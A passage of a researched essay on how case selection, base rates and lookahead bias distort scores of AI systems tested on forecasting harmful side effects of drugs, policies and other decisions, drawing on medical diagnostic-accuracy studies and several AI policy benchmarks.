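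Later researchers estimated its size by comparing studies of the same test that differed in design. Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity into one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = (s ÷ (1 − s)) × (c ÷ (1 − c))

A higher value means a better test, and a value of 1 means the test is useless. The value is about 13 for system A and 27 for system B. It does not depend on the harm share, so any difference between designs must come from something else, such as the choice of patients.

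A comparison published in 1999 covered 218 evaluations of medical tests from 184 studies. The diagnostic odds ratio was 3.0 times as high in evaluations that compared sick patients with a separate control group as in those that used an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). An overestimate of that size could make system B, which has 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity, look like a system that scores 90% on both.

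A second comparison, published in 2006, covered 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses (analyses that pool the results of earlier studies), none of which were in the first. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls reported a diagnostic odds ratio 4.9 times as high as the others, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so this result alone is compatible with a huge distortion or with none. Only five studies had this design, and they covered just two tests. The overestimate was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

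Other design features had smaller but clearer effects in the 2006 comparison. Studies that did not enrol patients consecutively, and so could leave out difficult cases, reported a diagnostic odds ratio 1.5 times as high (1.0 to 2.1) as studies that did. Studies that collected their data retrospectively reported one 1.6 times as high (1.1 to 2.2) as prospective studies.

The evidence was weaker in a later analysis of 705 studies from 49 meta-analyses, which estimated effects on sensitivity and specificity as well as on the odds ratio. The difference between studies with separate control groups and other studies was no longer statistically significant, and it varied widely between meta-analyses. However, *A Systematic Review Classifies Sources of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies* found consistent evidence that this design affects results, and that biases in general alter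 sensitivity more than specificity. It seems safe to conclude that separate sampling often inflates accuracy, sometimes severely. The threefold figure is an average from one set of studies, so it is unsuitable as a correction factor.

Sensitivity and specificity can also shift in studies that do not recruit the sick and the healthy separately. Across 6,909 such studies of medical tests, sensitivity tended to be higher and specificity lower where the disease was more common. In the quarter of studies with the highest disease rates, the odds of recognising a sick person were 1.47 times (1.37 to 1.58) those in the quarter with the lowest rates, and the odds of recognising a healthy person were 0.47 times (0.44 to 0.51) as high. That second change would lower a specificity of 90% to about 81%. One explanation is that places with more disease also have sicker patients and more people with similar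 complaints.

This pattern makes it harder to predict how a system will perform when it moves from a test where harm is common to a world where harm is rare. Its sensitivity may fall, but its specificity may rise, so it could raise fewer false alarms than the test suggested.

### From patients to decisions

The formulas apply to any yes/no prediction, so the arithmetic for systems A and B holds for decisions as well as diseases. The medical estimates of spectrum bias are harder to apply to decisions, because severe diseases and disastrous decisions are easy to recognise for different reasons.

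A severe disease usually produces more of whatever a medical test measures, but a terrible outcome may leave no trace in the description a forecaster sees, which covers only what was known before any harm happened. An accurate 1957 description of thalidomide would include no reports of injured children, and might well include the maker's claim that the drug was exceptionally safe. Famous cases could even be harder to foresee than ordinary harms, since people remember them partly because so few saw them coming. Other things make them easier. The system may have read about the outcome during training, and a person who writes the description afterwards knows which details mattered and is more likely to include them. Sensitivity on famous cases could therefore be higher or lower than on ordinary ones.

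The direction of the bias is clearer for specificity, which is probably overstated. A researcher who hand-picks harmless decisions to add to a list of disasters will probably choose plainly safe ones, such as a library's new opening hours. These are like the healthy controls in a medical study, and recognising them as safe shows very little about a system's foresight. A harder comparison for thalidomide would be another 1950s sedative that was also untested in pregnancy but turned out not to harm the embryo.

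Some medical studies also confirm positive test results with one method, such as surgery, and negative results with another, such as waiting to see whether symptoms develop. In the 1999 comparison, these studies reported a diagnostic odds ratio 2.2 times as high as those that used one method for everyone (1.5 to 3.3). In the analysis of 705 studies, the figure was 1.8 (1.0 to 3.1). Case sets of decisions can have the same fault. Public inquiries and lawsuits may have established what went wrong in the famous cases, while the researcher counts the rest as harmless because nobody has reported a problem. A language model trained on the same newspapers will tend to give the same answers as the researcher, even for decisions whose harm went unnoticed, and the test will count those answers as correct.

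Which proposals officials bring to a system also matters. In the 2006 comparison, studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test reported a diagnostic odds ratio half as high (ratio 0.5, interval 0.3 to 0.9) as studies that selected them by their symptoms. The researchers suspected that doctors treat the obvious cases without testing and never refer people who are almost certainly well, so the patients they refer are the doubtful cases. If officials consult a forecasting system only about proposals they are unsure of, it could do worse in practice than on a random sample of all proposals.

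## How often do ordinary decisions have serious side effects?

Adjusting a score for real use requires a base rate, and the 5% in the examples so far is invented. Nobody can count the side effects of all decisions, because most leave no record. But some fields list every decision of a certain kind, and researchers have used several of these lists to check how each decision turned out, famous or not. In drugs, crime prevention and weed control, the most serious kinds of harm followed between 0% and about 6% of decisions. Milder harms were more common, following up to 69% of decisions in some groups of drugs.

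### Fields with a full count

Drugs have the best records, because a regulator approves each one and then keeps collecting reports of harm. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed every new drug that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (abstract reprinted in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*). Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, counted withdrawals among drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009.

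Two later studies cover special groups of American drugs. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) covers drugs for rare diseases, known as orphan drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved on early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, while companies went on testing them. Of the 52 cancer drugs, 45 were also orphan drugs.

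*When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) used 15 systematic reviews, which try to find every sound study of a question, published or not. The programmes ranged from anti-bullying lessons to boot camps, and each study compared participants with similar people who had not taken part. Two papers on weed control, *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) and *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019), counted the species, mostly insects, that people had released to eat an invasive plant and that then attacked other plants.

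The largest samples of decisions come from website experiments, in which a company shows a new version of a page to randomly chosen users and the old version to the rest, then compares what the two groups do. Large companies run tens of thousands of these experiments a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026). *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) gives the approximate shares of changes that helped and hurt at Microsoft, where Kohavi had led such work.

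| Decisions | Counted by | What counted as harm | Follow-up | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 222 new US drugs, 2001–2010 | Downing and colleagues | Withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication | Median 11.7 years | 32% (71) |
| | | Withdrawal for safety | | 1.4% (3) |
| 528 new Canadian drugs, 1990–2009 | Lexchin | Withdrawal | 3 to 23 years | 4.2% (22) |
| 214 US orphan drugs, 1999–2018 | Fan and colleagues | Any safety change to the label | Median 6.7 years | 69% (148) |
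| | | Boxed warning added or strengthened, or sales stopped | | 14.5% (31) |
| | | Withdrawal for safety | | 0% (0) |
| 52 US cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | Mooghali and colleagues | Any safety action by the FDA | About 4 to 14 years | 69% (36) |
| | | New boxed warning | | 11.5% (6) |
| | | Withdrawal for safety | | 3.8% (2) |
| 574 crime-prevention programmes | Welsh and Rocque | More offending than in the comparison group | Often 6 to 12 months | 3.8% (22) |
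| 512 species released against weeds | Suckling and Sforza | Any recorded damage to other plants | To May 2012 | 8.4% (43) |
| | | Damage to a whole plant population | | 0.8% (4) |
| 457 species released against weeds by 2008 | Hinz and colleagues | Any recorded attack on native or useful plants | About 10 years or more | 13.1% (60) |
| | | Possible decline of a whole plant population | | 0.4% (2) |
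| Online experiments at Microsoft | Kohavi and Thomke | A worse result on the chosen measure | Usually weeks | About a third |

Nineteen of the 22 Canadian withdrawals were clearly for safety, and those 19 made up 3.6% of the drugs. Lexchin compares his total with the withdrawals of 16 of 548 drugs (2.9%) approved in the United States from 1975 to 1999, which Lasser and colleagues counted in 2002, and 16 of 289 (5.5%) approved by the European regulator from 1999 to 2009. The 1.4% for later American drugs looks low beside these, but it rests on three withdrawals, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.9%.

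### Severity

The share of the 222 American drugs counted as causing harm is 24 times as high under the loosest definition of harm as under the strictest. Most of the 71 affected drugs stayed on sale, but the FDA had given them a boxed warning, the most prominent caution on a label, or had told doctors and patients about a new risk in a safety communication.

This is also why the 69% for orphan drugs doesn't mean they are twice as dangerous as other new drugs. Fan and colleagues counted every safety-related label change, including newly listed interactions with other medicines, whereas Downing and colleagues did not count routine label changes. Even the 14.5% with a severe event sounds worse than it was, because for 23 of those 31 drugs, the FDA strengthened a boxed warning that the drug already had when it went on sale. Only eight drugs, or 3.7%, received their first boxed warning after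 that.

Whether a drug is withdrawn depends on its benefits as well as its harms. In 2013, sales of ponatinib, an orphan drug for leukaemia, stopped because it could cause life-threatening blood clots. Sales resumed two months later because the benefits seemed to outweigh the risk for a small group of patients. A headache pill with the same risk would have stayed off the market. The absence of withdrawals among orphan drugs may therefore reflect a lack of alternatives as much as safety.

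These counts also leave out harms that the regulator knew about from the start. Of the 214 orphan drugs, 63 had a boxed warning at approval. A researcher who builds an answer key only from later safety events would therefore mark some drugs with serious, foreseen side effects as harmless.

Whether a warning system looks useful can depend on the threshold for harm. The earlier System B has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, assumed here to be the same under either definition. About one in ten of its warnings about American drugs would be correct if harm means withdrawal, which has a base rate of 1.4%, compared with almost eight in ten if harm means any of the safety events that Downing and colleagues counted, which have a base rate of 32%.

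Suckling and Sforza offer a better model for setting a threshold than a list of regulatory actions, because they graded the damage itself. Their scale has five steps:

- minimal: the insect occasionally feeds on another plant
- minor: it damages the plants, but they recover
- moderate: it reduces reproduction across a plant population
- major: the population visibly suffers
- massive: the population collapses or a species disappears

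The researchers counted damage rated "moderate" or above as significant. Of the 43 species with recorded damage, 33 were at the lowest level of the scale and six at the second lowest, which left four that caused significant harm. One of the four was a weevil that attacks thistles, and the researchers acknowledged that its "moderate" rating might be too high. Lowering it by one level would cut the rate of significant harm from 0.8% to 0.6%.

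Hinz and colleagues count two species rather than the four counted by Suckling and Sforza, partly because they treat a cactus-eating moth differently. In 1957 people released the moth on Caribbean islands to control native cacti. It later reached Florida, either by itself or on imported plants, and now threatens a critically endangered cactus there. Suckling and Sforza include the moth. Hinz and colleagues exclude it because nobody released it in Florida, but they say that people should have expected it to spread. A researcher who scores the Caribbean release for a foresight test must decide whether damage in another country counts.

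The rate also depends on whether we count species or releases. Countries often release a species that others have already used, and Hinz and colleagues found 1,517 releases of their 457 species. Attacks on other plants followed 8.0% of the releases but involved 13.1% of the species. If the decision under test is one government's choice to release an insect, the lower figure applies.

### Useless and mildly costly decisions

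Most decisions that disappoint do no serious harm. Welsh and Rocque found 645 measured effects on offending in their 574 studies. Participants offended less in 232 of them and more in 22, and in the other 391 there was no clear difference. So 64% of the measurements did not show a reduction in offending, but only about 3% showed an increase. A forecaster who used 64% as the base rate of harm would overestimate it by a factor of almost 19. The programmes that had no effect wasted money and effort, which is a reason not to repeat them, but that waste isn't a side effect.

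People can easily make the same mistake with online experiments. Kohavi and Thomke report that about a third of experiments at Microsoft helped, a third made no difference and a third hurt. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine Bing, only 10% to 20% had positive results. People sometimes call the other 80% to 90% failures, which lumps together changes that did nothing and changes that made things worse.

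Even the third that hurt would rarely count as harmful here. "Hurt" usually means that a chosen measure, such as sales or clicks per user, fell for some users until the company ended the experiment. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*, a paper on the system used at Bing, recommends briefly making the service worse in some experiments because the company learns from the results. Such decisions do little harm, and a test that scored them as harmful would reward a system for predicting trivial losses.

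A decision can also succeed on its main measure and do harm elsewhere. Weisburd, Petersen and Fay (2024), in *The evidence shows that stop and frisk should not be implemented*, reviewed studies of police stopping, questioning and searching pedestrians. The policy reduced crime by about 13%, but the people stopped had worse mental and physical health and reported engaging in more delinquency. Judged only by the overall crime rate, the policy would count as a success. Welsh and Rocque's 3.8% has the same limitation because it covers only offending.

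The side effects of government regulations are harder to count. Reviews after the fact usually compare a rule's costs and benefits with what officials had predicted, and don't search for side effects. In 2000 the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compiled such comparisons for 28 rules and found that regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of three. A rule's cost doesn't show whether it did serious harm, so these numbers can't be used as a base rate for serious side effects. The sample was also limited to rules that somebody had already found worth studying.

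### Time

Half of the affected drugs in the study by Downing and colleagues had their first safety event more than 4.2 years after approval, as ecancer reporter Janet Fricker noted. In Canada, the median time to withdrawal was about three and a half years, and the longest was more than 21 years, for the synthetic hormone calcitonin. A researcher who checked each drug two years after approval would mark most of these as harmless in the answer key.

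The study by Lasser and colleagues covers the longest period. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that they estimated a 20% chance that a new drug would receive a new boxed warning or be taken off the market over 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings came within seven years.

A figure like that 20% requires some arithmetic, because researchers have not watched recent drugs for 25 years. Suppose they follow 100 older drugs for ten years. Serious harm appears in ten of them during the first five years and in another ten during the next five. They follow 100 newer drugs for only five years and find harm in ten. Dividing all 30 harmful drugs by 200 gives 15%, which is too low for a ten-year rate because half the drugs had no second five years in which to go wrong. Instead, the researchers take each period separately:

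share still harmless after ten years = (180 ÷ 200) × (80 ÷ 90) = 80%

The first fraction covers all 200 drugs, and the second covers the 90 older drugs that were still harmless after five years. The ten-year rate of harm is therefore 20%, assuming the newer drugs will fare as the older ones did. In Downing and colleagues' study, the ten-year figure was 30.8%.

Practice can also change between the old decisions and the new ones. Among weed-control releases, the share followed by attacks on other plants fell from 14.8% before 1961 to 5.3% in 1991–2008. Hinz and colleagues credit better testing, stricter rules or both. They left out releases after 2008 because those had had less time to cause trouble. The share of Canadian drugs withdrawn stayed between 3.9% and 4.4% in each five-year period, although the newest drugs had the shortest follow-up. Each period had only five to seven withdrawals,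 so this is weak evidence that nothing had changed.

Harm can also disappear with time. A programme in Montreal tried to prevent delinquency in disruptive boys. Three years after it ended, their mothers reported more delinquency than mothers in the comparison group did. Reports from teachers and the boys showed no such increase, and much longer follow-ups found no harm. Welsh and Rocque used the latest results for each study, so they did not count the programme as harmful. Their rule is sensible, but most crime-prevention studies stop after a year or less, which is too early to show whether harm fades or appears.

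### Harms that nobody looks for

A cohort count includes obscure decisions, but it can still miss their side effects if nobody looks closely for them. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found that the FDA approved 37 of 110 new drugs from 2009 to 2012 without any requirement or commitment for a new clinical study afterwards. Doctors could still report problems with these drugs, but they could easily miss a slight rise in a common illness.

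The FDA later took safety action on 12 of the 13 cancer drugs (92%) that had to undergo further trials with safety analyses, and on 24 of the other 39 (62%). Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring may help to find harm. But the FDA may have asked for safety analyses of the drugs it already worried about, and 13 drugs are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

Researchers disagree about how much damage from biological weed control has gone unseen. Suckling and Sforza accept that some minor effects may have been missed but think researchers would probably have noticed a shrinking plant population. Hinz and colleagues suspect that low rates in parts of Africa and Oceania partly reflect a lack of monitoring, and they call for more systematic checks after release. Both teams include people who work in biological control, so they have some interest in its reputation.

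Havens, Jolls and colleagues (2019), in *Risks and Rewards*, took a harsher view and wanted governments to use biocontrol less and monitor it better. According to Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?*, most of the studies they reviewed could not properly measure an insect's effect on the target weed's population growth. If researchers seldom measure this for the plant they want to destroy, they are unlikely to have measured it well for neighbouring plants. Hinz, Bourchier and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Havens and Colleagues (2019)*, replied that all the harms cited came from early programmes with lower standards. That is a good reason to expect less harm in future, but it does not show that anyone has searched thoroughly for harm in the past.

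Counts can be too high as well as too low. Let p be the true base rate, d the share of harmful decisions that researchers detect, and f the share of harmless decisions that they wrongly record as harmful:

measured rate = pd + (1 − p)f

Suppose 4% of crime-prevention programmes do harm, the rest have no effect, and studies detect half of the harmful ones. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, studies will also find significant harm by chance in about 2.5% of the programmes that have no effect. The measured rate of harm is then 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.025, or 4.4%. This is close to the true rate, but the studies have missed half of the harmful programmes, and more than half of the programmes they identify as harmful have no effect.

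Chance could explain the 22 harmful effects that Welsh and Rocque found. If none of the 645 effects had been real, chance alone would have produced about 16 harmful ones. It must have produced fewer than that, because many of the programmes worked, but Welsh and Rocque say they can't rule out sampling error where only a small proportion of results were harmful. Chance is a less convincing explanation for Scared Straight, which took young offenders into prisons to frighten them, because two of its seven studies found significant harm.

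### Decisions that never enter the count

People who decide to evaluate a programme may be unusually careful or unusually hopeful about it, and programmes that are not evaluated could be worse, or just smaller. Even when a programme is evaluated, the results may not be published. Of the 22 crime-prevention studies with harmful effects, 15 were unpublished reports or dissertations, so a search limited to published work would have missed them.

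None of the 15 reviews included the field's two best-known harmful programmes, so they are not among the 22. One is the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which the criminologist Joan McCord made famous with a thirty-year follow-up. Welsh and Rocque chose not to add the two programmes afterwards. Adding them because they were notorious would have raised the rate of harm from 3.8% to 4.2% (24 of 576).

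Fame can also distort a collection in the other direction. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes an agency's library of website experiments in which the new version won 257 of the 337 tests with a recorded winner, or 76%, far above the 10% to 20% at Google and Bing. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the total excludes undecided tests and many of the recorded wins were not statistically significant. But agencies also like to display their successes. Dooskin's company sells a system for predicting such results, so it has a reason to study this market but no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

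The rates in the table apply only to decisions that passed a safety check, because even a complete register leaves out the proposals that regulators rejected. The FDA and Health Canada reject some drugs, and regulators refuse to release insects that eat too many kinds of plant in the laboratory. An official who sees proposals before the check should expect a higher base rate of serious side effects. The register can't be used to calculate that rate, because a rejected drug has no record of harm in general use unless another country approves it, as happened with thalidomide.

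## How do existing AI tests choose their cases?

No published AI test appears to consist entirely of famous disasters, though someone may have compiled such a list for a blog post or a company's internal checks. Researchers who test language models on past policies mostly take their cases from academic studies. This makes the share of harmful cases lower than 100%, but other filters apply, because somebody had to study the policy and a journal usually had to accept the result. One test, He's set of 40 policies, also explicitly required cases to be prominent. It includes the Israeli daycare fines and Britain's minimum wage.

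### Forty prominent policies

He set three conditions for including a policy. At least one peer-reviewed study had to have measured its effect with a credible method, such as a randomised trial. The finding had to be clear, whether it was an increase, a decrease or no significant change. And the study had to be prominent enough that it was probably in the models' training data. The last condition suits He's aim of testing whether models reason correctly about counterintuitive findings, but it also excludes policies that few people have written about.

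He then classified each finding by what an informed layperson would have expected, and counted 13 as obvious, six as ambiguous and 21 as counter-intuitive. The models were GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. Each answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. One prompt contained only the question. Two added an instruction to work through causes and confounding factors first, one described the model as an experienced econometrician, and one included a claim that some analysts thought the policy had had no effect.

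The models were right in 79.6% of trials. They scored 98.7% on the 14 yes/no items but only 69.3% on the 26 items that asked for a direction. He attributes the gap to the simpler choice between two answers, but the answer key may also explain it. Going by the paper's list of cases, the correct answer to all 14 yes/no items is "no", so a program that always printed "no" would score 100% on them. These items therefore have the opposite fault to a set of disasters, because none of the policies had the suggested effect. The models may have scored well because they correctly identified the lack of effect, or because they tend to answer "no". Distinguishing these explanations would require some yes/no items whose correct answer is "yes".

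On the directional items, the correct answer is "decrease" 14 times, "increase" 12 times, and never "no significant change". A program that answered "no" to every yes/no question and "decrease" to every other question would get 28 of the 40 right, or 70%, without reading the name of the policy. GPT-4.1 scored 67.6%.

This gap in the answer key also affects the comparison between prompts. When He addressed the models as econometricians, they scored 53.3% on the directional items, against 72% for the plain question, and 65% of their errors were "no significant change". That cautious answer could never be correct on these items, though it might have been in a set that included some ineffective policies. The average of 69.3% also includes the prompt with the misleading analysts, which lowered accuracy to 34.2%. Without that prompt, the average would be about 78%. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning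 was 93.1%.

### Were the surprising cases harder?

On the directional items, the models were right about 69% of counter-intuitive findings and 68.2% of obvious ones. The surprising cases were no harder on average, perhaps because the models had read about them. He's main claim is about asking a model to reason step by step, which raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious cases but by only 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones.

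Both comparisons rest on eight counter-intuitive policies and 13 obvious ones. The 200 trials on each policy give a precise score for that policy but don't show how the models would do on others. The models scored lowest on two of the eight counter-intuitive policies, American laws allowing people to carry concealed guns (38%) and the daycare fines (39%). They must have averaged about 79% on the other six, so a different choice of two cases could easily have changed the result.

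The label "counter-intuitive" is uncertain too. He, an independent researcher and the preprint's only author, assigned the labels and then checked them against the predictions of three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine. Their agreement was weak, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each person predicted 25 or 26 of the 40 outcomes correctly. Only 19 outcomes were not labelled counter-intuitive, so each person must have correctly predicted at least six of those that were.

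Surprising outcomes in this set are often not harmful. Thirteen of the 21 counter-intuitive cases are yes/no items, where the surprise was that an expected effect didn't appear. One of the other eight is a study that found violent crime fell when violent films came out, apparently because potential offenders were in the cinema. A system that always predicts harm would do badly on such cases. But there is no reason to think that half of all policies have counter-intuitive effects, so a system that rejects the common-sense answer would probably do better on He's set than on ordinary policies.

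### Tests built from published research

Other researchers have collected large numbers of studies instead of choosing cases by fame. An early example is *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions* (2024), which used 74 published papers and reported 79% accuracy in predicting the direction of an effect.

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 744 peer-reviewed studies of policies in fields such as health, housing and employment. Many of the policies are obscure, such as government support for rural grocery shops. But the model's main task is to design a study of the policy, not to predict what the policy did. It has to choose a statistical method, the groups to compare and the other factors to control for. Another model then marks the design against a version that experts have checked.

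Only three of the 45 points depend on the direction of the effect and the explanation for it. A system could get every direction wrong and still score 93%. The score is therefore almost useless as a measure of foresight, although the collection might be a good source of cases.

Shi and colleagues kept 74 papers from 2025 separate because the models might have memorised older ones. GPT-5.1 scored 0.58 out of 1 on the 2025 papers and 0.75 on the 670 older ones. On the three points for direction and explanation, it scored 0.52 and 0.78 respectively. Memorisation is a plausible reason for the gap, but the two groups also differ in other ways. For example, 57% of the new papers compare changes over time between affected and unaffected groups, compared with 36% of the older ones.

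The largest collection, *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), contains 10,490 findings that language models extracted from 2,595 papers in five leading economics journals and three leading finance journals. The system being tested reads a description of the setting and predicts whether one thing raised another, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) uses the same four answers and builds on the same collection, so any bias in how Lee and colleagues chose their findings carries over.

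Lee and colleagues tested 19 models and found that they did worst when the study had found no significant effect. Average accuracy was 19% in these cases, compared with 78% when the correct answer was an increase and 64% when it was a decrease. This weakness hardly lowers the overall scores, because most of the findings are increases or decreases. The best models still reach about 84% on the basic task.

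The overall score would be much lower if the cases came from a field where null results are common. Suppose a system correctly predicts 75% of real effects and 19% of null results. If null results make up 10% of the case set, its accuracy is 69%. In Welsh and Rocque's reviews of crime prevention, 61% of the measured effects showed no clear difference. At that share, the same system's accuracy would be 41%.

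The 19% may make the models look worse than they are, because a study with few participants can fail to find a statistically significant effect even when a model was right to predict one. Even so, most models seem to predict an effect whenever they are asked about one. Those predictions are often right when the questions come from leading journals, which tend to publish papers that found an effect.

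The way Lee and colleagues filtered their findings can also remove side effects that a foresight test needs. Three language models rated each finding on six criteria, and a low average on any one of them excluded it. One criterion was whether the finding was a central claim of the paper. If an economist studying whether a subsidy raised employment mentions in passing that it also raised pollution, the filter would tend to remove the pollution finding.

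### Tests built from official records

A researcher can also start from decisions and measure what followed. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for Weibo, a Chinese social network where users can attach corrections to other people's posts. They took five changes to the feature's rules between 2023 and 2025, such as introducing payments for approved corrections. For each change, they asked what would happen to four measures of activity, including the number of corrections submitted, over the first two weeks and over days 29 to 90, which gives 40 questions.

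To write the answer key, they estimated from earlier data how much activity there would have been without the change. If actual activity was within 20% of the estimate, the correct answer was "stable". They chose 20% after looking at how evenly it would divide the answers among the three categories. The final key had 16 increases, 13 stable results and 11 decreases.

An even split makes it harder to score well by always giving the same answer, since always saying "increase" would be right only 40% of the time. But it means that the 13 stable results do not show how often a rule change makes little difference, because a wider band would have produced more of them. Nothing suggests that anyone chose the band to favor a particular model, but fixing it in advance would have ruled that out.

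The model GPT-6 Astra got 66.7% of these questions right, while 12 people who knew the Weibo feature averaged 50%. This is not a clear win for the model, because the 40 questions are far from independent. Seven of the eight correct answers for the first rule change are "increase". Based on the answer key, a forecaster who gave the best single answer for each of the five rule changes would score 70% with only five guesses. Fan, Han and colleagues note that the questions share events and have overlapping time windows.

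*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,233 laws and other official measures, including some never adopted. A curator checked each one against an official publication. For the main test set of 679 cases, people used public evidence to record which groups each measure affected and whether it helped or harmed them. A system has to predict both, as well as whether a proposal will pass.

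### What the tests can count

The tests differ most in whether they include cases with no effect and whether they record harm.

| Test | Source of cases | Role of prominence | Cases with no effect | Is harm scored? | Can false alarms be counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | 40 policies with peer-reviewed studies | Required | None of the 26 directional items; "no" is correct for all 14 yes/no items | No | Only on yes/no items that suggest a harm |
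| Shi and colleagues | 744 peer-reviewed policy studies | Not required, but someone had to publish a study | Not scored separately | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | 10,490 findings from eight leading journals | Indirect, through the choice of journals | A minority | No | Only wrong predictions of an effect |
| Fan, Han and colleagues | Five rule changes on Weibo | Not a condition | 13 of 40 answers are "stable" | No | Only wrong predictions of a change |
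| Le and colleagues | 1,233 official measures | Not a condition | Not an option once a group counts as affected | Yes, for each affected group | In part |

A system can wrongly predict an effect without raising a false alarm, for example by being too optimistic about whether a training scheme will raise wages. A researcher could turn the economic findings into a test of harm by marking which direction is bad for each outcome. That is easy for deaths and unemployment, but harder for outcomes like house prices, where a rise hurts buyers and helps owners.

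Le and colleagues deal with this by recording harm separately for each group, but their labels don't separate side effects from intended effects. One of their examples is the American ban of October 2022 on exporting advanced AI chips to China. A system could predict harm to Chinese buyers from the policy's purpose alone. Harm to an American manufacturer that loses customers is closer to a side effect. To use these cases in a foresight test, someone would have to mark which harms the government intended and set a minimum severity for the others.

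False alarms are also hard to count in this test, because the records name only some of the groups that a measure affected. Le and colleagues therefore put more weight on how many of the named groups a system finds than on how many extra ones it suggests. An extra group might be a mistake, or its losses might never have been recorded. A researcher can more safely count the times a system predicts harm to a group that the record shows was helped.

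## Does the model foresee the outcome or remember it?

Fame also distorts a score independently of the harm share. A language model's training text contains the outcome of a famous case and usually the lesson people drew from it. A system asked what Facebook's 2018 ranking change would lead to may have been trained on hundreds of articles that give the answer, but no such articles exist for a proposal an official is considering today.

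Suppose a system remembers the outcomes of a share m of the harmful decisions in a case set and always predicts harm for those. On the rest its sensitivity is s₀. Then:

measured sensitivity = m + (1 − m)s₀

A measured sensitivity of 90% could come from a system that remembers none of the cases and catches 90% of harmful decisions. It could also come from a system that remembers 80% of the cases and catches half of the others. On new decisions, the first would still catch 90 of 100 harmful ones, but the second would catch only 50. Correcting for the base rate doesn't fix this, because that correction relies on the measured sensitivity.

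### Lookahead bias

Lookahead bias is an inflated forecasting score that arises because the model's training text already contained the outcome. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define it more strictly. They split an outcome into two parts:

outcome = best forecast from the information available at the time + error

The error is, by definition, unpredictable from anything known at the time. If a model's forecasts correlate with it, the model must be using later information.

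For most decisions, nobody can separate the predictable part of the outcome from the unpredictable part, so a correct answer about thalidomide could come from skill or memory. Sarkar and Vafa therefore chose very close elections, whose outcomes are almost entirely unpredictable. They gave Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, the biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 races for the US House of Representatives, and told it to use only information from before election day. It picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time, even in races with a margin between 0.5% and 2%. Some of the leaked information about the results may have come from the biographies themselves, since Ballotpedia, which supplied them, updates its pages after elections.

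That explanation can't account for the result of their other test. They took the opening remarks from 1,000 calls that companies held with investors between September and November 2019, and asked Llama 2 to predict each company's risks for 2020. They told it to consider only information up to the date of the call, but 6.8% of the answers mentioned "COVID-19", a name that did not exist when the calls took place.

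Without that instruction the figure was 12.2%, so telling the model to ignore later knowledge removed a little under half of the most obvious leaks. Its effect on the less obvious ones is harder to determine. "Pandemic", "disease outbreak" or "supply chain" appeared in 26.6% of the risk predictions for 2020, compared with 19.7% of those for 2019, which were based on calls from 2018. A warning about supply chains looks like ordinary prudence, so a reader who saw only one such answer could not tell whether knowledge of the pandemic had influenced it.

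Telling the model to ignore later events changes what it writes but not its parameters, which don't store knowledge by date in a way that would let a prompt exclude everything after a given year. An answer without anachronisms is therefore poor evidence that the model has ignored what came later.

### The fake-date tests

In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Eliseev and Seleznev, economists at the Bank of Russia, checked the instruction without relying on tell-tale words. They asked models to forecast American interest rates, inflation and economic growth one year ahead.

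Eliseev and Seleznev gave the model the latest figures for all three and told it to use no other knowledge from after a cutoff three years before the real date. One version of the prompt gave the real date, such as 15 May 2005. The other gave the same figures and cutoff but said the date was 15 February 2030. If the model ignored everything after the cutoff as instructed, its forecasts should not differ between the two versions. The researchers collected 100 forecasts for each version at each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and compared the two sets statistically.

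They tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, three leading openly available models from 2025. None passed on any of the three variables. The gaps were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

When the prompt gave the November 2008 figures with their real date, the models usually interpreted them as the start of a recession. When the same figures were dated 2030, the models emphasized inflation more. Kimi-K2 often mentioned events after the cutoff, such as stress in the financial system. DeepSeek gave sensible reasons that someone could have derived from the figures alone, so only the comparison with the 2030 forecasts suggested that it might be remembering the outcome.

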